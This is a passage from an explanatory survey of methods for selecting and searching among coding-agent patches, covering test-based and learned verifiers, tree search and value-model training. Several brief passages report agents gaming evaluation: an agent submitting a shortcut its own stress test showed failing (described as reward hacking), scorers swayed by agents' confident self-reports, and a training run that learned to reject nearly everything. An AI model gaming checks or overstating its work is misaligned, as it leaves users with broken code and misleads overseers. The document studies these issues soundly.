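The combined method narrowed the selection gap from about 21 points to 13. It first keeps only the patches that the scorer ranks highest, then filters them with the regression tests. Each surviving patch gets one point for every generated test it passes, plus the scorer's probability. Because that probability can't exceed 1, at this stage it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of generated tests. For example, if one patch passes eight tests with a probability of 0.4 and two others pass seven with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, their totals are 8.4, 7.8 and 7.3, so the first patch wins.

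Generated tests often leave candidates tied. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests never triggered the bug, so they passed with or without the fix. Many others failed even on the developers' fix, mostly because the tests were buggy themselves. Toxic tests were rare, but on a few tasks they made up as much as 10% of the total.

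The trajectory scorer rarely produces ties, but it can give too much weight to the agent's account of its own work. In one failed attempt at a sympy issue, the scorer's network attended most to the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue, handled edge cases and found that "the fix works". This is only suggestive, because attention is a weak guide to why a model gave an answer. In another experiment, a scorer trained on patches alone resolved 37.6% of tasks, against 42.8% with full trajectories. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign of reliance on the agent's remarks. But a trajectory also includes the output of commands and tests, which is legitimate evidence and may account for some of the difference.

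Tests and the learned scorer have different weaknesses, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. An agent's confident summary may affect the score its trajectory receives but doesn't change test results, and a badly written test doesn't affect that score. Using the scorer for the initial cut added 1.2 points, probably because it removed some wrong patches that toxic tests would have favored.

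Both kinds of test helped. Adding only regression tests to the scorer gave 47.4%, and adding the generated tests as well raised this to 51.0%. Extra tests also helped more than extra patches. From a baseline of 47.6% with 16 attempts, five more attempts at the fix raised the result to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost much less.

### Predicting a test report without running the tests

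Running tests requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, which is often difficult to set up. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the test results instead. The model reasons through the patch and the tests, then writes a report of which tests it predicts will pass and a verdict of success or failure. They query the model three times for each candidate and submit the candidate with the highest average verdict.

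The coding agent resolved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one candidate per issue and 68.2% when this verifier chose among eight. On the same candidates, R2E-Gym's trajectory scorer reached 59.4% and a scorer from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%.

The comparison is unfair because the SWE-World verifier's prompt contains the developers' fix, the hidden tests and an analysis of the bug that another model wrote using both. R2E-Gym's scorer works from the issue, the trajectory and the patch. Nobody has the fix, hidden tests or analysis for a new bug, so a developer can't use the 68.2% figure to predict how well choosing among eight patches would work.

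The verifier judged individual patches correctly only 75.4% of the time, even with the reference fix in its prompt, and a larger version was correct 77.0% of the time. These results are more relevant to training agents on old issues, where the fix and tests exist but nobody can get the project to run. If the project does run, executing the tests is more accurate.

### Asking for evidence instead of a score

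Trajectory scorers produce a number without a reason that can be checked. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 180 scores from an earlier system, LLM-as-a-Verifier, which compares recorded attempts in pairs, and found that 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so this clustering doesn't prove that the ranking is bad. But in 14 of the 36 tasks, the top two candidates were less than 0.02 apart, and a little randomness in the scoring could easily reverse them.

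Agent-as-a-Verifier replaces the score with a *certificate*, a record of what the candidate should satisfy, what the system checked and what it found. One model extracts claims from the agent's trajectory. A model also lists the conditions for finishing the task, based on the task statement and basic information about the starting files. For this step, the model isn't given the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine success as passing the tests it happened to run.

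A critic model then looks for a case in which every condition on the list holds but the task is unfinished, or one in which the task is done but a condition fails. Other models propose ways to check each condition, run the checks on the finished work and review the results. Ordinary code computes the verdict, on a scale from "refuted" to "verified". A check that crashes counts as no evidence, and a trajectory alone isn't enough for a "verified" verdict.

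The test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, with five recorded attempts per task. Selection mattered on the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a passing attempt on 30 of them. LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 24 with the same underlying model, and on about 28 in its best published setup, which used a different model.

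However, the scoring was generous because a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place had passed. A scale with five verdicts probably produces more ties than a decimal score, so this rule probably favors the new system. With only 36 tasks, a lead of two over the best published setup is weak evidence that the new system is better.

The certificates make the errors easier to diagnose. In two of the six failures, the system accepted a wrong attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two more, it applied a requirement too literally and rejected the only attempt that had passed. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

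The system also caught an error that the benchmark missed. One task asked for fast code to find a small matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. An agent added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices, and the benchmark accepted the code after testing it on a single random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the shortcut returned a wrong eigenvector. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the grading. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, since the failing matrix mixes numbers near 10^23 with numbers below 1. But the agent submitted the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix.

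The same system can send failed checks back to an agent that is still working. This raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks passed from 63 to 73 out of 87, but took about ten times as long. An agent given that much time without the verifier might also have passed more tasks.

### Searching for an input that breaks the program

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to look for inputs that make a program fail. Arbiter reads a contest problem and one program, runs any tests it chooses, and returns a verdict. If it rejects the program for any reason other than a compile error, it must also supply code that generates an input on which the program should fail. A separate judge, whose results Arbiter can't access, checks that the input is valid under the problem's rules and that the program fails on it.

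In an early training run, Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by rejecting nearly everything. It almost stopped running code, and its accuracy on separate validation problems stayed below 60%. In the final scheme, the model earns 0.05 points for a correct rejection and another 0.75 if it also gives an input that breaks the program. No single input can prove a program correct, so a correct acceptance earns the full point.

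Training raised from 40.61% to 62.67% the share of wrong programs that Arbiter could break. On 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. Two thirds of those programs were wrong, so rejecting every program would have scored about 67%, only slightly below the model's accuracy before training. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger general model, broke 75.69% of the wrong programs without running any code, so specialized training mainly helps a small model catch up.

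Deng and colleagues also tried penalizing false acceptances more heavily. On the harder Olympiad problems, this raised precision from 77.78% to 80.98% but lowered recall from 76.67% to 62.86%. They left the penalty out of the final model, partly because a false rejection can discard a correct program during selection.

Arbiter was run up to eight times on each program in a pool, and the program with the most "accepted" verdicts was chosen, with ties broken at random. The results below are for pools of 64 programs written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. OJBench is another set of contest problems.

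| Selection method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 28.9% |
| CodeT | 70.5% | 32.1% |
| Best earlier method | 73.7% | 34.9% |
| Arbiter, one run per program | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Arbiter, eight runs per program | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| Perfect choice | 86.3% | 50.0% |

The figures for the earlier methods come from published work that used different pools and amounts of computation, so Arbiter's lead over them is only approximate. The comparison with perfect choice is more convincing because it uses the same pools. Eight runs of Arbiter closed about nine tenths of the gap between random and perfect choice on LiveCodeBench, and about eight tenths on OJBench. Arbiter also improved with larger pools. On LiveCodeBench, a single run scored 76.8% with eight programs per pool and 82.6% with 64, while CodeT scored 72.7% with eight.

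The selection step used only the verdicts and never checked whether the proposed inputs caused failures. So the search for failing inputs improved selection by improving Arbiter's judgment. This method suits contest problems better than GitHub issues because contest problems are specified more precisely.

### The token cost of choosing

Verification can use more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) than generating the candidates. Han and colleagues measured this for DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding agent that uses a combined method like R2E-Gym's. A trajectory scorer reads all the candidates and keeps half, regression tests and generated tests narrow the field, and the agent uses the scorer's ratings to choose among those that remain. With 16 candidates, generation took about 850,000 tokens per task and verification about 1,050,000. Most of the verification tokens went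 to the scorer rereading every trajectory.

LatentSift replaces that first reading. A model computes lists of numbers called *hidden states* as it generates text, and normally discards them. LatentSift keeps them and compares them with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at other tasks. It compares the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it received separately, giving more weight to later steps. A candidate ranks highly only if it looks more like the successes on all three. LatentSift averages this ranking with one from a small trained scorer and keeps the top half. The usual scorer then reads only the candidates that remain after the tests.

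| Agent and first filter | Tasks resolved | Verification tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, its own scorer | 59.26% | 1,035,000 |
| DeepSWE-Preview, LatentSift | 60.06% | 392,000 |
| R2E-Gym agent, its own scorer | 46.56% | 600,000 |
| R2E-Gym agent, DeepSWE's scorer | 49.70% | 599,000 |
| R2E-Gym agent, LatentSift | 47.73% | 305,000 |

The savings are large, but the gains in accuracy are too small to mean much. The 0.8-point gain on DeepSWE-Preview is four tasks out of 500. The R2E-Gym agent resolved more tasks with DeepSWE's scorer than with LatentSift, but used about twice as many tokens.

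Keeping a correct candidate is also fairly easy when only half are discarded. When the 16 candidates for a DeepSWE-Preview task included a correct one, LatentSift kept at least one correct candidate 97.7% of the time, and a random half did so 93.2% of the time. On the R2E-Gym agent, keeping the trajectories with the fewest steps led to 47.60% of tasks being resolved, almost the same as LatentSift. That rule did worse than LatentSift on DeepSWE-Preview, at 58.39%, but it requires no stored examples or hidden states. LatentSift needs both, so developers can't use it with closed models they can access only through an API.

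## How does tree search explore candidate edits?

A system that uses tests or learned scorers chooses among finished candidates, and it usually generates each one from scratch. Ten attempts at the `kernS` bug would each have to find the same function, and an attempt that failed at its last edit would waste the useful work before it. *Tree search* saves the intermediate states of an attempt, so the system can go back to one and try something else.

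### Monte Carlo tree search

A search tree consists of *nodes* joined by *edges*. In code repair, a node is a saved state of the codebase, along with the record of how the agent got there. An edge is an action, such as searching for a function, writing a plan, editing a file or running a test. The root is the codebase before any work on the issue. For the `kernS` bug, the first edge might be a search that finds the function. From there, one edge could lead to a version that gives `kern` a value at the top of the function, and another to a version that rewrites the line that crashed. A path from the root to a finished patch is a trajectory, and two trajectories can share their early steps.

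The tree of all possible edits is far too large to explore in full. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made famous, grows a small part of it by repeating four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each node until you reach a node to work on.
2. *Expansion.* Take a new action from that node and save the result as its child.
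3. *Evaluation.* Estimate how good the new state is.
4. *Backup.* Pass the score up to every node on the path back to the root, updating each one's average score and its count of visits.

Suppose a branch has averaged 0.7 over six visits, and a new state below it scores 0.2. Backup lowers the branch's average to (6 × 0.7 + 0.2) ÷ 7, or 0.63, which makes the search a little less likely to select that branch next.

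"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Early game programs evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. Random edits would almost never fix a bug, so searches over code instead run tests or use a model to estimate a candidate edit's value.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) points out that simpler methods are special cases of this procedure. Repeated sampling expands only the root, while repeatedly repairing one program expands only the newest node. A tree search can do either, or anything in between.

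### SWE-Search's selection rule

SWE-Search applies MCTS to whole codebases. It saves versions of the codebase in a git-like tree of commits so it can restore any earlier state, which not every environment allows. At each node, a second model, the *value agent*, evaluates the state using the results of any existing or new tests that the coding agent has run. The value agent, which has no special training, is prompted to return a score and a written explanation. If the search expands the same node again, the coding agent receives this explanation of what went wrong in its first attempt.

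AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search* that a language model can do both jobs if it gets some guidance for each kind of state.

The search scores an action *a* from a state *s* as follows:

score = V + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) + α·e^(−β(d−1)) − γ·√d

- V is the average value of the states that the search has reached through this branch.
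- The second term favors branches that the search has rarely tried. N(s) counts visits to the state and N(s,a) counts how many of them took this branch. The constant C sets how much weight exploration gets.
- The third term is a bonus for states near the root, where the depth d is small. It starts at α and fades at a rate set by β, which encourages the search to try several different approaches early on.
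- The last term is a penalty that grows with depth, so that the search doesn't follow one long chain of actions forever. Because of the square root, each further step adds less to the penalty than the one before.

The first two terms are the standard rule for MCTS, and SWE-Search added the depth terms.

Suppose a state has ten visits and C is 1. One branch has a value of 0.5 after two visits, and another has a value of 0.7 after six. A third branch with a low value accounts for the other two visits. All the branches are at the same depth, so the depth terms cancel. The first branch scores 0.5 + √(2.30 ÷ 2), or 1.57, and the second scores 0.7 + √(2.30 ÷ 6), or 1.32. The search picks the first branch, despite its lower value, because it has had fewer visits. If the next two visits to that branch leave its value at 0.5, its score falls to 1.29, while the second branch's score rises slightly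 to 1.34, and the search switches to the second branch.

The depth terms affect a search only when it compares nodes from different levels of the tree. With illustrative settings of α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.1, they add 0.40 to the score of a node at depth 1 and subtract 0.18 from that of a node at depth 4. SWE-Search's value agent gives scores from −100 to 100, so an exploration term of about 1 would have almost no effect unless the system rescaled the scores or the constants.

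### What the value agent adds

The value agent uses a different prompt for each type of state. The prompt for search actions covers whether the request was relevant and specific enough. The prompt for edits covers correctness and test coverage, and includes instructions to penalize missing tests and unnecessary changes. Antoniades and colleagues found these separate prompts crucial for accurate scores. This makes sense because opening the right file changes no code, so an agent given a general prompt about whether the bug is fixed could score that useful step low.

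On one sympy issue, the agent made a wrong fix without testing it properly. Low scores from the value agent led it to write new tests, which exposed the mistake. In another example from Antoniades and colleagues, an agent kept running the same faulty tests until the value agent's feedback prompted it to try something else. These are chosen examples, so they show how the feedback can help but not how often it does. Feedback from a value agent that has misread the issue would presumably mislead the agent.

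The main experiment tested five models on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. Each issue got at most 100 search iterations, followed by a final debate to choose among the finished patches. The baseline was a single run of the same agent without the search.

| Model | Without search | SWE-Search | Gain in points | Gain relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 | 21% |
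| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 | 37% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 | 30% |

SWE-Search reports an average improvement of 23%, calculated by dividing each gain by the new score. The usual method, dividing by the baseline, gives about 30%. The search resolved about 15 more issues out of 300. Llama's result is uncertain because the main table lists 17.7% and a separate table of pass@1 results lists 21.0%.

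The gain is probably real, because all five models improved by similar amounts. For any single model, though, it could be luck. GPT-4o's gain of 5.3 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

### The tree or the extra compute?

A search with up to 100 iterations uses far more computation than a single run, so the five-point gain combines the effects of the tree, the value agent's feedback, the final debate and the extra computation. Plain repeated sampling can produce gains of this size too. The trained picker that Zainullina and colleagues tested added 12 points to GPT-4o's score without a tree. They used a different subset of SWE-bench, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. Still, SWE-Search's main results can't show that a tree is the best use of the extra computation.

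A fair test would give repeated sampling the same budget as tree search and the same way of choosing the final patch. Several later studies come close, mostly on short programs, where each attempt takes less compute.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) introduced Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), one of the first systems to combine Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with a language model that acts, evaluates its own states and reflects on failures. LATS was tested on programming, among other tasks, but the paper's comparison with repeated sampling used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several facts. With GPT-3.5 and 50 trajectories, LATS answered 63% of the questions correctly, against 38% for the best of repeated attempts. The difference is large, but it is weak evidence that LATS would also beat repeated sampling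 on code.

*CodeTree* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes several strategies for solving a problem, writes a program for each, and then repairs the programs. An evaluating model scores the nodes of the search tree, abandons weak ones and determines when to accept a solution. The paper compares this method mainly with resampling, which writes 20 independent programs and filters them with the visible tests, and Reflexion, which keeps repairing one program using test results and written notes on its failures. Every method had the same budget of 20 programs per task.

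| Method | GPT-4o, five benchmarks | GPT-4o, CodeContests | Llama 3.1 8B, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 76.9% | 32.7% | 66.7% |
| Reflexion | 79.7% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Tree, breadth first | 75.8% | 35.8% | 65.0% |
| Tree, depth first | 76.5% | 36.4% | 64.9% |
| CodeTree with evaluating model | 80.6% | 43.0% | 66.0% |

The two trees in the middle expand nodes in a fixed order, and with GPT-4o they did slightly worse than resampling on average. The full system did better because of its evaluating model, but it beat Reflexion by only two problems out of 165 on CodeContests. Most of its lead over resampling there might therefore come from repairing programs with test feedback, which doesn't require a tree. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, resampling did best, probably because the model was too weak to serve as the evaluator.

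The budget also counts only programs. It leaves out the text that CodeTree's evaluating model reads and writes. There is a lot of this text, and resampling doesn't need it, so the comparison still somewhat favors CodeTree.

On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, GPT-4o mini solved 84.8% of problems with the full system. This fell to 82.1% when the evaluating model didn't score nodes, 81.7% when it didn't do a final check on solutions that had passed the visible tests, and 81.1% when it couldn't abandon a node. The differences are small, but they suggest that deciding when to abandon a node or accept a solution was at least as useful as ranking the nodes.

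### How wide should the tree be?

Misaki and colleagues have a more basic objection to LATS and SWE-Search, which is that both fix the number of children a node may have. This is harmless in a board game, where each position has a finite list of legal moves. But a language model can give a new answer every time it gets the same prompt, and repeated sampling works because it uses that variety. If a tree allows only a few children per node, the search can try only a few of those answers from each node, however large its budget.

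AB-MCTS adds an option at every node to generate one more child. Each node is a complete answer, with a score such as the share of public tests it passes. To choose between generating a new answer and repairing an old one, the system keeps a probability distribution over the score each option might produce. It draws one random score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with uncertain results will sometimes get the highest draw, so the system keeps trying it until the evidence is clearer. This procedure, called *Thompson sampling*, serves the same purpose as the exploration term in SWE-Search's rule.

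Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming contests and machine-learning competitions, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It consistently beat both repeated sampling and ordinary MCTS at the same computational budget. This is good evidence that tree search can improve results beyond what extra compute alone achieves when the task supplies a reliable score for each answer. A GitHub issue usually doesn't come with such a score, since the existing tests may not cover the bug.

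Node size also varies between systems. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes PG-TD, which searches token by token and scores programs with test cases, and RethinkMCTS, which searches over the reasoning that precedes the code. In VerMCTS, a formal verifier checks the partial program at every node, so the search can abandon a wrong start before finishing the program. None of these methods is easy to apply to a large codebase, where a single test run may take minutes and a partial fix may not run at all.

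### Branching from saved steps in a real codebase

The closest thing to an equal-cost comparison on real codebases is by Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*. Their baseline makes ten attempts at each issue from scratch. SWE-Replay also makes ten, but after the first, each has a 50% chance of branching from a step in an earlier attempt. It uses no value estimates. Instead, it picks the step in three stages:

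1. It discards attempts whose final patch fails a regression test.
2. It groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had opened, and favors the rarer groups. A group with one step is about 2.5 times as likely to be picked as a group with ten.
3. Within the group, it favors steps where the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these were difficult decisions.

The system restores the codebase by applying a saved record of the edits. If the agent changed anything else, for example by installing a package, the system repeats the original actions. Both methods then drop patches that fail regression tests and take a majority vote among the rest.

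| Model and agent software | Ten fresh attempts | SWE-Replay | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 58.0% | 60.2% | $1.52 → $1.32 |
| Devstral Small 2, mini-SWE-agent | 62.2% | 63.2% | $1.53 → $1.36 |
| Devstral Small 2, Live-SWE-agent | 63.2% | 65.0% | $1.54 → $1.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 75.4% | 75.6% | $2.88 → $2.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent | 75.6% | 75.8% | $2.93 → $2.59 |

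These results are on SWE-bench Verified, where each issue counts for 0.2 points. The savings of 11% to 17% are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. The savings have an obvious cause, since a branch doesn't have to regenerate its early steps.

Ding and Zhang also tried having a language model score each step and branching from the steps with high scores. This resolved 54% of 50 issues, compared with 56% for branching at random and 60% for SWE-Replay's own rule. Those gaps are only one to three issues and could easily be chance. Scoring the steps clearly raised the cost, from about $1.50 to $3.31 per issue, with no sign of better results.

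Ding and Zhang did not test SWE-Search itself because its prompts don't fit current agents. SWE-Search has one prompt for judging a search and another for judging an edit, and its agent uses a fixed set of tools. Most newer agents write their own shell commands, and a single command can search, edit and test at once.

Ding and Zhang also give a simplified mathematical argument for branching. They assume that each issue has one correct trajectory, that branching from any step on it always leads to a fix, and that branching from a wrong trajectory almost never does. A branch is then at least as likely to be correct as a fresh attempt, if the system chooses which steps to branch from better than at random.

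But this counts repeated successes. If branches from wrong trajectories never work, a branch can succeed only when the system already has a correct patch. Suppose also that a fresh attempt succeeds 5% of the time. Ten fresh attempts would then produce at least one correct patch 40% of the time, but SWE-Replay would do so only about 24% of the time, because around half of its later attempts are branches. Extra copies of a correct patch would help that patch win the majority vote, but they wouldn't increase the number of issues with at least one correct patch.

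The assumption is too pessimistic. In one case, the issue description pointed to a file called `message.py`, and the fresh attempts kept editing that file without fixing the bug. SWE-Replay branched to `utils.py`, where the cause was. Its attempts also opened rarely visited files more often in general, which best explains any gain in accuracy.

### Searching over plans

When a search branches late in an attempt, the new branches keep the original plan, and that plan may be the problem. Bystroński, Piotrowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Beyond Discrete Search*, search over plans instead. Their system represents short descriptions of strategies as points in a mathematical space, tries points near the ones that have worked best, and avoids points it has visited recently. The agent makes a full attempt at the issue with each new plan.

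One experiment compared tree search with resampling on 50 issues that the agent had failed to solve in three tries. Each method got 50 attempts per issue. The search solved 23 issues, including all 17 that resampling solved. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison may still be unfair. The agent ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's outputs as repeatable as possible. If resampling used the same setting, it lost much of the variety it depends on.

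The search also relied on the benchmark's hidden tests to score each attempt. The system's score of 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.2%, is therefore closer to pass@N than to the result of a single submitted patch, so its apparent parity with much larger models' single attempts is weak evidence that it performs as well as they do.

### Letting the model choose where to resume

A fixed selection rule chooses branches by their statistics, without using their contents. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with a model that reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume, and writes an instruction for the next stretch of work. The system restores only the path to that state, so failed attempts elsewhere in the tree don't fill the model's context. When the model proposes a patch, it reviews the summaries again and either approves the patch or goes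 back to another state.

The system was compared with FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. Both systems used a 9-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and could keep about 32,000 tokens in context. The third system below is FoldAgent prompted to split the repair into small steps.

| System after training | Resolved, one attempt | Solved in at least one of three | Minutes per attempt |
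|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 43.3% | 57.8% | 6.4 |
| FoldAgent, small steps | 45.2% | 58.2% | 10.0 |
| TreeFlex | 54.9% | 68.0% | 29.3 |

TreeFlex's lead of ten points or more is less decisive when time is taken into account. Three FoldAgent attempts take about 19 minutes, and at least one of them is correct for 57.8% of issues. One TreeFlex attempt takes 29 minutes and resolves 54.9%. FoldAgent would reach 57.8% only if a selector always picked a correct attempt when there was one, so TreeFlex may still do better in practice, but a good selector could remove most of its advantage.

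The comparison is fairer before training, when the two systems took similar amounts of time. FoldAgent with small steps resolved 49.5% in 22 minutes, and TreeFlex resolved 51.1% in 25 minutes. Training widened this 1.6-point gap, partly because it made FoldAgent with small steps worse, apparently through a flaw in its reward.

It is also unclear how much returning to earlier states helps TreeFlex. It did so in 43% of its attempts before training and only 12% after, yet it resolved more issues after training. Some of its advantage probably comes from keeping its context short and finishing properly, whereas FoldAgent often ran out of context before it could submit anything.

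### Do the gains last with stronger models?

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. With Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in any of the comparisons on real codebases, branching resolved one more issue out of 500 and cut the cost by 12% to 17%. No comparable experiment exists for the best models of late 2026, and their scores on SWE-bench Verified are already too high for that benchmark to show much of a gain.

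Results on harder benchmarks, where search might have more room to help, are mixed so far. With Devstral Small 2, SWE-Replay raised the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Pro from 28.7% to only 29.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, it raised the share from 31% to 38%, or 21 more issues out of 300. Nothing in the method explains why the second gain is so much larger.

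Antoniades and colleagues found that the benefits of searching longer level off. They suggest this is because models produce few truly different solutions, even with feedback, and are bad at planning how to divide their effort. Stronger models may be better at both. But they also make fewer mistakes that a search could undo, and they can notice a failed test and backtrack within a single attempt.

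A tree search has to select a correct patch as well as find one. *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) branches at key decisions and shows the agent what happened when it chose differently. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, it found a correct patch for 55% of issues but submitted one for only 47%.

Another option is to use tree search only during training, so that the finished model doesn't need it. *From Search to Policy* describes a method that uses tree search to generate varied attempts at repairing code, then trains the model on them. This raised pass@1 by up to 4.4 points over the same kind of training without the tree.

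## How does a search judge work that is not finished?

Tests are a poor measure of progress on an unfinished patch. An agent that has found the code it needs to change, `kernS`, but hasn't edited it yet fails the same tests as an agent still reading the wrong file, although it is much closer to a fix. A search that chooses between unfinished attempts needs value estimates that reflect this difference.

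Many systems estimate an *action-value*, Q(s, a), which is the probability that the attempt ends in a correct patch if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The state is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Suppose an agent has just found `kernS`. If it would succeed in 60 of 100 continuations after running the failing input, and in 30 of 100 after editing the function immediately, the action-values are 0.6 and 0.3. These values depend on the agent, since a stronger one might recover from a hasty edit more often.

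A system can get these estimates by prompting a general model for a score, as SWE-Search does, or by training a value model on past attempts with known outcomes. Prompting requires no training data, but the scores are not fitted to how often this particular agent succeeds. A trained value model can be fitted to that, but training is expensive, and the estimates may be worse for agents that differ from those in the data.

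### Measuring the real value of a step

Researchers can measure these probabilities directly by restarting the agent many times from the same point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for 47 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues by an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B. Each attempt required 331 continuations on average, so the method is useful for studying value estimates but impractical for guiding a search.

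In one attempt to fix an issue in matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was a file search that led the agent to the wrong class. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the agent instead lost its chance of success over several steps. The largest drop in that chance came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 attempts.

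Models that read the attempts rarely found these drops. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed attempt. At 66% of the marked steps, the measured success rate did not fall. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts. The 66% is probably too high, because many measurements used only 16 continuations on each side of a step and could easily miss a small drop. Marking a mistake in hindsight is also a different task from scoring the next action. Still, the result casts doubt on whether a prompted model's judgment of a step tracks the agent's chances of success.

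Accurate values for unfinished work would help a search decide when to start over. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting a failing attempt at the right moment would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting where the models flagged a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Why a search often can't go back

Tree search has to return to earlier states. Coding agents usually work in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. Zainullina and colleagues argue that such an environment is often *non-serializable*, meaning that software can't reliably save and restore its state.

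A container's running programs are harder to copy than its files. Docker supports a tool called CRIU that saves and restores running programs, but it can't guarantee to preserve shared memory or the channels through which programs communicate. Restored programs may also get new ID numbers and lose their connection to the program that started them. If an agent started a web server in the background to reproduce a Django bug, the server might not work in the restored container.

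The alternative is to repeat all the agent's actions in a new container. This is slow if the actions include compiling code or running long tests, and it may not reach the same state, because results can depend on the clock or the order in which programs run. Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of 94 recorded attempts exactly, even after masking harmless differences such as timestamps. A less strict check would pass more of them, since not every difference in output affects the repair.

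SWE-Search and SWE-Replay avoid much of the problem by restoring mainly the files. Zainullina and colleagues accept that this can work but expect it to fail on bugs that involve timing or outside systems, and their own methods never return to an earlier state.

### Looking one step ahead

In *one-step lookahead*, the agent samples K possible next actions, a value model estimates Q for each, and the agent executes only the one with the highest estimate. Because the agent executes only one action per step, it never has to restore the environment to an earlier state.

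If the estimates were exact and the agent could compare every possible action, this rule would never make it worse. Q assumes that the agent carries on as usual after the next action. Choosing a better action at the step after that as well can only raise its chances. Real estimates are inexact, but a value model can make many mistakes and still help. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that the guided agent does at least as well as the original if, on average over the states it reaches, its chosen actions are at least as good as the original agent's usual ones.

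*Trajectory selection* is a form of best-of-N that uses the value model to score N attempts and submits the one whose last action has the highest estimated value. Lookahead can also guide each attempt.

### Training a value model when the reward comes at the end

The value model is the same model that chose among GPT-4o's patches. To train it, Zainullina and colleagues collected 6,500 issues with fixes from 2,500 Python repositories. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B attempted the issues, the projects' tests graded its patches, and the agent trained on some of its successes before trying again. Several rounds produced the 80,000 training trajectories. To turn Llama 3.1 70B into a value model, the researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number at the end of each of the agent's turns. The value model's prompt identifies which version of the agent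 is acting, because action-values depend on the agent.

The only reward is 1 for a solved issue or 0 for a failure, at the end of the trajectory. Training needs a target for every earlier step too. The simplest choice is to use the final result for all of them, but then a good first step gets a target of 0 whenever the agent makes a mistake later. *Temporal-difference* learning instead uses the model's current estimate for the next step as the target. That removes much of the luck, but the estimate may be wrong. A method called TD(λ) mixes the two:

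target for a step = (1 − λ) × current estimate for the next step + λ × target for the next step

The target for the last step is the actual result. (This version leaves out discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.) Suppose an agent finds `kernS`, runs the failing input, and then makes a wrong edit and submits it. The result is 0, and the targets are:

| Step | Current estimate | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.7 |
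|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find `kernS` | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 2. Run the failing input | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 3. Submit a wrong edit | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.7, the target for step 2 is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.06. The target for step 1 is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.06, or 0.22. The model still learns that this attempt failed, but the failure counts less against finding the right function.

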